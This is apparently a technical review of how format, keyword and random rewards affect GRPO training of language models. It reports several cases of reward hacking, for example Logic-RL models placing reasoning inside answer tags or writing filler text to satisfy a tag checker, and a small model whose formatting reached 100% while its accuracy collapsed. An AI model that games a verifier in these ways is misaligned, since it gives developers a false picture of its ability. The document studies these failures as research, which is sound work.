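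A small weight does not always limit the effect of a format reward, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all five rollouts for a hard question are wrong and two of them have the right layout. Those two receive an advantage of +1.22 and the others −0.82, whether the format reward is worth 1 point or 0.1. On questions the model cannot solve, the format reward is therefore the only signal, and a small weight does not weaken it. This fits a pattern that Verma (2026) describes as a common puzzle in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, where the format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near 0. Verma advises developers to reward the layout only when the answer is also right, and explains the mechanism but does not test it in a controlled experiment.

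Soon after DeepSeek's release, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in a tag checker. The models were trained on puzzles in which they had to work out which islanders were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. Under the early format rules, the models skipped the reasoning section, put the reasoning inside the answer tags, or guessed repeatedly. Some repeated the question or wrote "thinking process here" in place of reasoning. Others returned to the reasoning section after giving an answer.

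Xie and colleagues tightened the rules as each loophole appeared. In the final version, each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the answer had to be readable. A response earned 1 point for correct formatting and lost 1 for incorrect formatting. The answer then earned 2 points if it was fully correct, −1.5 if it was wrong and −2 if it was missing or unreadable. In total, a correctly formatted response earned 3 points with a correct answer and lost half a point with a wrong one, while a response with no readable answer could lose 3. They also put the opening reasoning tag at the end of the prompt, which made the format much easier for a base model to follow.

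The researchers called their reward "nearly unhackable". That seems too strong, because they enforced the layout with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. These can count tags but can't distinguish genuine reasoning from other text between them. Still, the strict rule did not stop a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from learning the task. It improved from 19% to 89% on the puzzles, though it is less clear how much the rule contributed. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, kept writing Python code blocks that broke the format, even when the researchers penalized them.

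A month later, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *SimpleRL-Zoo* that strict format rules can hinder a model's learning. They trained ten base models on mathematics, normally with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They compared this reward with one that also gave −1 to any response without the required layout. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B soon wrote much longer responses, but its accuracy did not improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format at first, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became shorter. With the correctness reward alone, the average score across six mathematics tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for the Llama model and from 40.3% to 55.2% for the Qwen model.

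Zeng and colleagues explain that a base model often breaks the format at first, so the penalty falls on many correct solutions. In the four rollouts from the first example, the correct boxed answer earns 1 under the penalty, the wrong boxed answer 0, and both unboxed answers −1. The corresponding advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90. Training therefore encourages the wrong boxed answer and discourages the correct unboxed one. The gap in average advantage between boxed and unboxed answers is three times the gap between correct and wrong answers.

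The two papers are hard to compare. Both deducted a point for a bad format, but Xie and colleagues made the format easier to produce and used an instruction-trained model for their main run. These choices cannot fully explain the different results, because they found nearly identical training curves when they started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Responses in their puzzle experiment also grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps, while responses from Zeng and colleagues' Qwen model eventually got shorter. Zeng and colleagues concluded that developers should keep answers checkable without imposing a rigid layout.

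Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether a separate format reward is useful. *InftyThink+* trained models to reason in rounds, each passing a summary to the next. A program has to find the summary, so a malformed response ends the attempt and usually earns almost nothing. The paper argues that a format reward is therefore largely redundant and could favour superficial imitation of the template. Similarly, in Hu and colleagues' experiments, rewarding correct answers inside tags also taught models to use the tags.

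In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a case where a separate format reward helps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 13 prompt templates, some of which asked for tagged reasoning or a tagged check of the work. Each template had its own format reward, which counted tags and gave partial credit. When the researchers removed these rewards and left only the accuracy reward, the model largely ignored the templates and wrote in its usual style. Its accuracy was lower throughout than with format rewards, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps, whereas the version with format rewards was still improving after 2,000. The accuracy check read a boxed answer under every template, so unlike the one in *InftyThink+*, it did not encourage the extra tags. The benefit seems to come from the varied ways of reasoning that the format rewards preserved, rather than from any one layout.

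### Format training that destroyed accuracy

A small open experiment from 2026 used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, and 100 grade-school word problems. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with the final answer in tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. The share of correctly formatted responses rose from 43.8% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 22.8% to 2.5%.

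The accuracy measure took the last number in a response, wherever it appeared, so a change in layout alone should not have lowered it. One possible cause is that the model learned to write the tags without working through the problem, since doing the work earned no extra reward. Most of the drop came in the first 20 steps, after which 96.8% of responses had the right format and accuracy was down to 6.0%. From then on, nearly all rewards were equal, so training could do little to restore the arithmetic. The experiment was run only once and each test used only 50 problems, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

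A second run with the same model rewarded correct answers wherever they appeared in the response. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 33.5%, but the share of responses with the tags fell from 39.0% to 6.2%. Rewarding correct answers evidently does not preserve formatting that the checker doesn't require.

### Mathematics without reference answers

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reported gains from a similar kind of reward. Their format rule required a box with valid mathematical content, which they checked with an algebra program. It accepted `\boxed{\frac{3}{2}}` whether or not 3/2 was the answer, but rejected an empty box and nonsense such as `\boxed{x +* 2}`. They trained some models on this reward alone and others on a version that also depended on length:

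$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1 - \left(1 - \dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{x - p}{1 - p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ is the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. A response with a valid box earns $1 + R_l$, and one without it earns at most 0. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a valid response of 1,536 tokens earns 2 points, while one that uses all 3,072 earns 0.

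The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, in percent. The correctness column is a comparison run with reference answers.

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
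| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B (based on Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format reward and the correctness reward produced almost the same accuracy for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. After that, the format-only run stopped improving. The length term made responses longer again later in training, and accuracy rose with them. An earlier reward that simply grew with length lowered accuracy, and 52.9% of responses hit the length limit by step 54.

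In the best result, rewarding format and length beat rewarding correctness by 3.8 points on the 7B model. This overstates the advantage, because 2.2 of those points come from two extra problems out of 30 on the AIME. The more important finding is that a reward that doesn't use the answers worked nearly as well as one that does. This also held on three tests that Qwen models are unlikely to have memorized, where average accuracy rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and to 16.3% with the correctness reward.

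Xin and colleagues conclude that training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. In support, they sampled 64 responses per problem and counted a problem as solved if any response was right. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 94.0% of MATH-500 both before and after format-only training. The initial score left little room for improvement, but it does show that the model could already solve most of these problems.

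Some of the improvement may come from responses becoming readable. In a separate comparison on MATH-500 with sampled responses, format-only training raised the share with a correct format from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If only well-formatted responses could count as correct, accuracy among them rose from 70.7% to just 72.8%, compared with 77.9% after training with the correctness reward. On this estimate, most of the format-only gain comes from responses that became readable, while the correctness reward taught the model something beyond formatting.

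### Partial credit and a format floor

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times. A model can fail to give any answer on this task, whereas a response in mathematics usually gives one answer after one stretch of reasoning.

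Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches a reference word for word after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that the model gives. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Marie Skłodowska Curie", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but exact match is 0. The last reward, F1 plus format, is the same as F1 except that a well-formed response with no correct words earns 0.1 instead of 0.

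The table gives exact-match accuracy on seven tests after up to 180 training steps, averaged over three runs per reward. The untrained model scored 9.2%. The last column shows how many responses stopped before completing an answer on the four tests that require linking several facts.

| Reward | Exact match | Gap between best and worst run | Broke off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 5.2 points | 22.8% |
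| F1 | 30.5% | 3.5 points | 12.7% |
| F1 plus format | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 5.0% |

The exact-match reward came last in all three sets of runs, even when scored by exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact matches were so rare that most groups of five rollouts earned only zeros, which gave the model nothing to learn from. They did not record the variation within groups, so this remains a hypothesis. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same tests they report, and only one of the three gaps is clearly larger than the error this could introduce.

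The format floor had almost no effect on accuracy. Compared with F1 alone, it gained 0.9 points in two sets of runs and lost 1.0 in the other. It made the model more likely to finish, but among finished responses with two searches, accuracy on those four tests was 34.1% with the floor and 37.8% without it, so many of the extra answers were probably wrong. In one set of runs, the floor produced the highest training reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training, because it also rewards well-formed wrong answers.

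Partial credit does not always work better than exact match. Jayadas and colleagues cite an earlier study of larger search agents, in which a plain F1 reward did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers. An additional penalty fixed this. Jayadas and colleagues' own model never stopped giving final answers, even without the format floor, and they could not explain why.

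### Ability, useful layouts and training time

Differences in the base models' initial ability probably explain part of the disagreement. Xin and colleagues warn that their method needs a base model with strong latent ability, but measured accuracy is a poor guide to that ability. They measured DeepSeek-Math-7B at 1.0% on MATH-500 before training and 27.4% after training with the format reward. Zeng and colleagues measured the same base model at 19.4%, so much of the apparent gain was probably ability that the first test had missed. The half-billion-parameter model had less latent ability, since it solved fewer than a quarter of its grade-school problems even when the checker accepted the last number in the response, wherever it appeared.

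How often a model uses the required layout before training also matters, because a strict penalty punishes many correct answers when the model rarely uses it, as with Llama-3.1-8B. Xin and colleagues applied the same rewards to six models, and Zeng and colleagues applied the format penalty to two. These experiments only partly test the influence of the starting model, because the models differ in size, family and earlier training all at once. A better test would teach one model the layout to different degrees and then train every version with the same reward.

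The layout may also accompany good work in one setting and poor work in another, and $J$ measures this difference. A box with valid mathematics often ends a complete solution, whereas a pair of tags can enclose any guess. The three-word phrases of Egashira and colleagues test this idea for wording, though their verifier also rewarded correct answers. None of the format experiments here reports how often correct and wrong responses had the layout before training. Developers could easily measure this by sampling responses from the model before training.

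Training time is a weaker explanation for the collapse. Under the format-only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B levelled off after it had learned the layout and stayed there up to step 100. The half-billion-parameter model lost most of its accuracy while it was still learning the tags, so stopping once it had learned them would not have prevented the loss. The late decline of Qwen-2.5-7B under the format penalty fits this explanation better, but that reward also depended on correctness. Training time can also change how rewards compare. In one run of the search study, the exact-match reward reached 24.9% by step 180 and 31.8% by step 310, slightly ahead of F1 plus format. These observations come from individual training curves, and no experiment here isolated the effect of training further after the model had learned the format.

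The small open experiment directly tested whether a reward for correctness prevents the collapse. It trained the same half-billion-parameter model on a reward weighted 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format. The share of responses with the tags rose from 39.0% to 83.8%, and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5% instead of falling to almost nothing.

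## Test-score gains that come from where the answer is written

The test harness, the program that runs a test and scores the responses, has its own answer extractor. If this extractor looks for the answer in the same place as the training verifier did, a model that has learned to box its answers can score higher without answering more questions correctly. Such gains are most misleading on tests outside the training subject, because researchers often take a gain there as a sign that the model's reasoning has improved in general.

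### Scoring the same responses twice

Lyu measured how much of such a gain is due to format by scoring the same responses with two extractors. A harness extractor $h$ comes from public evaluation or training code. The fixed extractor $\omega$, which Lyu wrote, accepts an explicitly stated answer either in a box or in the text, and applies the same rules to both models. If it finds no stated answer, it counts the response as wrong instead of guessing. Each extractor gives a gain from the original (base) model to the model after reinforcement learning (RL):

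$$g_{\text{rep}} = \text{acc}(\text{RL}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h)$$

$$g_{\text{fix}} = \text{acc}(\text{RL}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)$$

Here $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the reported gain and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the fixed-extractor gain. The format gain is $D = g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}$, and the format share is $D / g_{\text{rep}}$.

The earlier question about a runner's average speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Lyu gave 500 of its questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to the version that Zeng and colleagues had trained on mathematics. An extractor that reads only boxes gives a gain of 30.6 points, and the fixed extractor gives 9.8. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8 / 30.6, or 68%. Other public extractors give very different gains on the same responses:

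| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points overstates the true gain. The fixed extractor failed to find an answer in 56 of the base model's responses but only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, often because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. If the true gain was close to 1 point, nearly all of the 30.6 points came from format.

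### Four pairs of released models

Lyu then pooled results from four pairs of models, each with a public base model and a version trained from it with RLVR alone. Two pairs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B, and all four trained models came from Zeng and colleagues' research group. The tests were ARC-Challenge, MMLU (which covers dozens of school and professional subjects) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version with up to ten options per question). Lyu used up to 500 questions from each test and two prompts, one that asked for the final letter in a box and one that didn't.

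Each comparison covers one model pair on one test, with one prompt and one harness extractor. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons that had a clearly positive reported gain and in which the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models. The mean reported gain was 22.5 points, and the mean fixed-extractor gain was 4.0. The format share, which is the total format gain divided by the total reported gain, was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). This interval reflects the choice of questions but not the variation between models. When Lyu pooled every readable comparison with a non-zero reported gain, the share fell to 75%.

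Training made the model put its answers in boxes more often. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% before training to 58.3% after. The share rose even more, from 34.7% to 81.9%, on questions where neither model hit the length limit. The increase is therefore not explained by responses that hit the limit, which often end before they reach a box.

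On two mathematics tests with open answers, MATH-500 and GSM8K (grade-school word problems), by contrast, almost none of the gain came from format. At least 96% of the readable responses had a box both before and after training, and the mean gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor.

Because the fixed extractor might favour one of the models, Lyu also had language models read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the correct answer or which model wrote each one. By their readings, the format share was 77%. Where the extractor had found an answer, they agreed with it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers it had missed in about a tenth of the responses, and those answers were more often correct after training. Under a rule Lyu set in advance, the result was inconclusive on whether the two methods agree on the exact share, but by both methods, most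 of the gain comes from format. No person has checked the responses.

### How far the 82% applies

The format share depends on Lyu's choices of extractor and prompt. The two box-only extractors account for 89% of the total reported gain, and Lyu chose to apply them to these tests, though their own repositories do not. Their format shares were 85% and 83%, compared with 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also looks for letters in the text. The share was 79% with the prompt that asked for a box and 86% with the plain one. In a pilot with a different prompt, it was only 31% for one pair on MMLU. Under that prompt, the base model often gave no readable answer, and most of the remaining gain came from giving one.

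The 82% is also not a share of the gains that the models' developers published. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Zeng and colleagues reported a rise from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's responses to the prompt that asked for a boxed answer, the score rises from 24.0% to 55.8% with the box-only extractor and from 53.6% to 57.4% with the fixed one. The three scores before training differ by almost 30 points, although those after training are within 2 points of each other. The size of the published gain may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers measured the base model. Finding out how much of that gain came from format would require generating new responses with Zeng and colleagues' prompt and settings.

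Lyu's result covers only multiple-choice tests outside the training subject. Too few comparisons on multiple-choice mathematics were usable to tell whether the unfamiliar subjects or the multiple-choice format caused the effect.

One larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, showed almost no effect. Its format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. But size may not be the cause, because this pair also came from a different training recipe. Training had moved few answers into boxes, since the base model already boxed 99.2% of its responses when asked to and the trained model boxed only 14.8% when not asked.

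In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training changed the format of responses so that the fixed extractor missed more of the answers. Accuracy measured with this extractor fell by 19 points on 100 questions. Among the responses from which it could extract an answer, accuracy was about the same before training (73.8%) and after (75.5%). Scores from a fixed extractor can therefore also change because of format when ability has not changed.

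### Familiar and unfamiliar formats

If format gains come from moving answers, they should be large when the reward requires an unfamiliar format and small when it requires one the model already uses. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested this on GSM8K. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to write its answer after the marker "####" and another to write it in a box. When the extractor accepted only the trained format, accuracy rose by 69.1 points for the marker but by only 6.9 for the box, which the model already used. SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face that initially used neither format reliably, gained about 30 points with each.

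Chang and colleagues also computed two scores for models trained with the marker. The strict score counts only a number after "####", while the lenient score also counts the last number in the response if the marker is missing. The format shares in the last column use the lenient score as the fixed extractor.

| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Lenient gain in points | Format share |
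|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +4.1 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | −0.2 | 101% |

Learning the required format can therefore account for most of a gain, even on the training subject, if the model rarely used that format before training. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for correct answers without requiring the marker, its strict score rose by only 7.3 points, compared with 62.7 when the marker was required. Rewording the test prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%.

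Two people also judged a sample of responses without knowing whether each was written before or after training. Their judgments confirm that the strict score overstates the improvement for both small models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they estimated the real gain at between 2.1 and 4.8 points, but the interval runs from −27 to +30, so the sample is too small to show that the answers improved. Both small models' gains on the lenient score are clearer evidence of a modest improvement, since their intervals exclude zero.

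A similar confusion arises without any training. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found in *The Calibration Floor* that when models revise their own answers, accuracy can change mainly because answers become readable or unreadable.

### Format features inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* traces the same effect to a model's internal activity. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward that required a correct answer in tags or a box. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of text. Training strengthened features for breaks between steps, LaTeX delimiters and arithmetic operators, and weakened some features for the objects and units in the problems.

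To test whether the strengthened features caused the gain, the researchers added them to the activity of the untrained model. The share of responses with a valid tag or box rose from 9.2% to 60.0%. Strict accuracy, which requires the trained format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Lenient accuracy rose from 27.5% to 33.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Adding random directions did not have the same effect. The intervention reproduced the strict gain without changing the model's weights, but it did not isolate format, because the added features included those for arithmetic operators.

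Longer training also improved the answers themselves. After 2,000 further steps, lenient accuracy was 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the original model. Strict accuracy had risen from 5.0% to the same 40.8%, because nearly every response now used the required format. By these figures, format accounts for 25.0 of the 35.8 points of strict gain, or 70%. The model also learned the format first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete within 50 steps.

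### Base models that score too low

A format gain can also result from measuring the base model poorly. In the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower scores. In several cases, the trained model scored below the untrained model's standardized score. The essay suggests that the low base-model scores may come from missed answers, unsuitable formats, sampling settings, length limits or a lack of worked examples in the prompt.

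One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training, while other evaluations put it at about 64%. The paper reported a gain of 16.4 points from a format reward and 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers. Measured from the 64% starting score, the format reward added almost nothing, and rewarding correct answers added about 14 points.

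This calculation may understate the trained models' gains, because they might also score higher under the better set-up. Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not retest the trained models, so they show that the gains are uncertain but not how large they are. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* (2025) reported that its findings held across several prompts, and also that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. The starting score is therefore very sensitive to the prompt. Leaked test problems may also inflate it, a possibility that *Reasoning or Memorization?* examines.

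In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, adding worked examples to the prompt raised an untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%. Prompting could replace nearly all of the training gain on GSM8K but only about a third of it on MATH-500.

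Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their models' individual responses, which would let others rescore them with a second extractor. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses, a rate developers can measure before training. In Lyu's main result, the extractor that found the most base-model answers gave the smallest format share.

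## Rewards for a keyword, and rewards unrelated to correctness

A box or a pair of tags usually has some connection with a finished answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that connection by training models on rewards that were random or deliberately wrong. One model's accuracy on a standard mathematics test still rose by more than 20 points. They call such rewards spurious, meaning they have little, no or negative correlation with correctness. They also rewarded models for using the word "python", to test one explanation of the gains.

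### Five rewards on the same test

The main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialized for mathematics. Each training step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, and a run lasted 300 steps. The table shows the five reward rules and the gain each produced on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
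|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the reference | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Format | it contains a box with something inside | +13.8 |
| Incorrect label | its answer matches a majority-vote answer that is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |

For the incorrect-label reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems on which the majority answer was wrong. Their figures changed slightly between drafts, so the gain from the format reward differs from the one Chandak and colleagues cited. The abstract of the February 2026 revision still lists gains of 29.1 points for ground-truth rewards and 21.4 for random rewards.

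Accuracy should have drifted under coin-toss rewards and fallen under rewards based on incorrect labels, according to the rule that Rad and colleagues derived for random errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a strong prior, meaning a model's habits from earlier training, can override these predicted effects.

The gains were smaller on newer problems. On the 2024 AIME, the ground-truth reward added 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect-label and random rewards each added about 10. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than any of the models, the ground-truth reward clearly helped most, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so differences under about two points mean little.

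Most of the gains also disappeared when Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight models outside the Qwen2.5-Math series. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, improved substantially only with ground truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved with ground truth and majority vote, but its accuracy stayed flat or fell with the spurious rewards.

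### Solutions in code that never runs

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no way to run it. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a program that applied the distance formula. It then made up the program's output, 10.816653826391969, which is accurate to 14 decimal places, and gave the correct answer, 3√13.

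Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. For responses without code, the first version of the paper reports 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% matches the overall score of 49.4%, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.

The model probably picked up this habit from its earlier training data. It stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar test problems, but it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, co-author Nathan Lambert suggests that Alibaba trained the model on problems with the same wording as the test but different numbers. He adds that such guesses about Qwen's training are hard to confirm.

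During training with the spurious rewards, the share of responses that reasoned in code rose from 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. The share reached about 90% within 15 steps with most rewards, while random rewards raised it more slowly but eventually to 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards, the share also jumped at first, then gradually fell as the model became more accurate when reasoning in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards teach the model more than a preference for code.

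### A reward for the word "python"

These observations show only that code and accuracy rose together. To test whether more code causes higher accuracy, Shao and colleagues increased the use of code directly. One method was a prompt that forced every response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The other was a keyword reward:

$$R_{\text{python}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains the string ``python''} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

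This reward does not depend on the answer. Within 20 training steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses used code. Accuracy rose in both Qwen2.5-Math models by at least as much as it did with the forced opening. The other models improved little.

The accuracy of each model's code before training largely explains this. The table covers the four models that used code. The second-to-last column shows the Youden's index that a "python" reward would have on their untrained responses, calculated from the other figures. The last column shows the effect of the forced opening on MATH-500.

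| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | $J$ | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +0.30 | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +0.38 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −0.06 | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −0.02 | −2.8 |

The word "python" is a weak sign of a correct answer for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and a very weak sign of a wrong one for the other two, though the 40.0% for OLMo is based on only ten responses. Rewarding the same string can therefore help one model but have no effect on another, or harm it. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, for example, accepting any response with "python" made accuracy collapse.

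The index in the table compares responses to different problems, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same problem. If a model tends to use code on easier problems, the index makes code look better than it is. The forced opening is a fairer test because it changes the method on every problem, and its effect is in the same direction as the index for all four models. It also lowered the scores of two Llama models that never used code on their own, by 21.6 and 28.6 points, but raised the score of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which never used code either, from 3.0% to 13.0%.

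### Which problems the model gained on

Shao and colleagues then estimated how much of the gain came from switching to code. They divided the 500 test problems into four sets according to whether the model used code before and after training. For each set $d$, they calculated its share of the total gain:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{net increase in problems solved in } d}{\text{net increase in problems solved overall}}$$

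Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain came from problems on which the model had switched from ordinary language to code. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B the share was 78.7%. Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate with code than with ordinary language, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it had switched from code to ordinary language.

The pattern is clearest in the random-reward run. The counts below come from the percentages the paper reports for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 150 steps, when its score had risen from 49.4% to 65.0%.

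| Method before and after | Problems | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code, then language | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Language, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Language, then language | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |

The switch to code accounts for 64 of the 78 additional problems the model solved. On the problems where it had already used code, it did slightly worse than before, so random rewards did not improve its code reasoning.

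However, the accounting does not prove that code caused the whole gain. The share of problems solved rose by 48 points on the 33 problems where the model kept using ordinary language and by 45 points on those where it switched to code, so something else must have improved its written solutions. Shao and colleagues mention that training also easily encourages the model to stop repeating text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to the chat template, the fixed text that Alibaba's settings put around each question. The untrained model does much worse with this template than without it, and training with any of the rewards raised the score roughly to the untrained model's level without the template. Part of the gain may therefore be recovery from an awkward prompt. The placeholder prompt that the Spurious Rewards team tried helped the untrained model almost as much as random-reward training did.

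### How random rewards could push in one direction

The incorrect-label reward could plausibly provide a useful signal in two ways. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so responses that match them contain mostly sound reasoning. A response must also state a readable answer to match any label, so this reward works partly as a format reward.

Random rewards are harder to explain because they don't depend on the text at all. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so it penalizes responses that score below the mean. If most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct, most of the penalized ones are too, so the correctness of the rewarded responses can't explain why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues propose an explanation based on clipping, GRPO's limit on how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability. Their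 argument has four steps.

*Random rewards have zero expected advantage.* The advantages in a group add up to zero, and every rollout has the same chance of a reward, so each rollout's advantage is zero on average. A group in which only some rollouts are rewarded still changes the model, but without clipping these changes have no preferred direction. The reward probability made little difference to the eventual gain in accuracy. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether each response had a 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, but did not change when the chance was zero.

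*Clipping makes the expected update non-zero.* Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollouts. For a rollout with advantage $A$, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once $\rho$ is above 1.2, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down, but a positive one still pushes it up. With random rewards, the average update is therefore

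$$\mu \times \begin{cases} +\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\epsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho \le 1+\epsilon \\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\epsilon \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla\rho$ is the direction that raises the token's probability and $\mu$ is a positive constant. Clipping has an effect only if the algorithm makes several updates from the same rollouts, because $\rho$ starts at 1. Shao and colleagues made eight updates from each batch.

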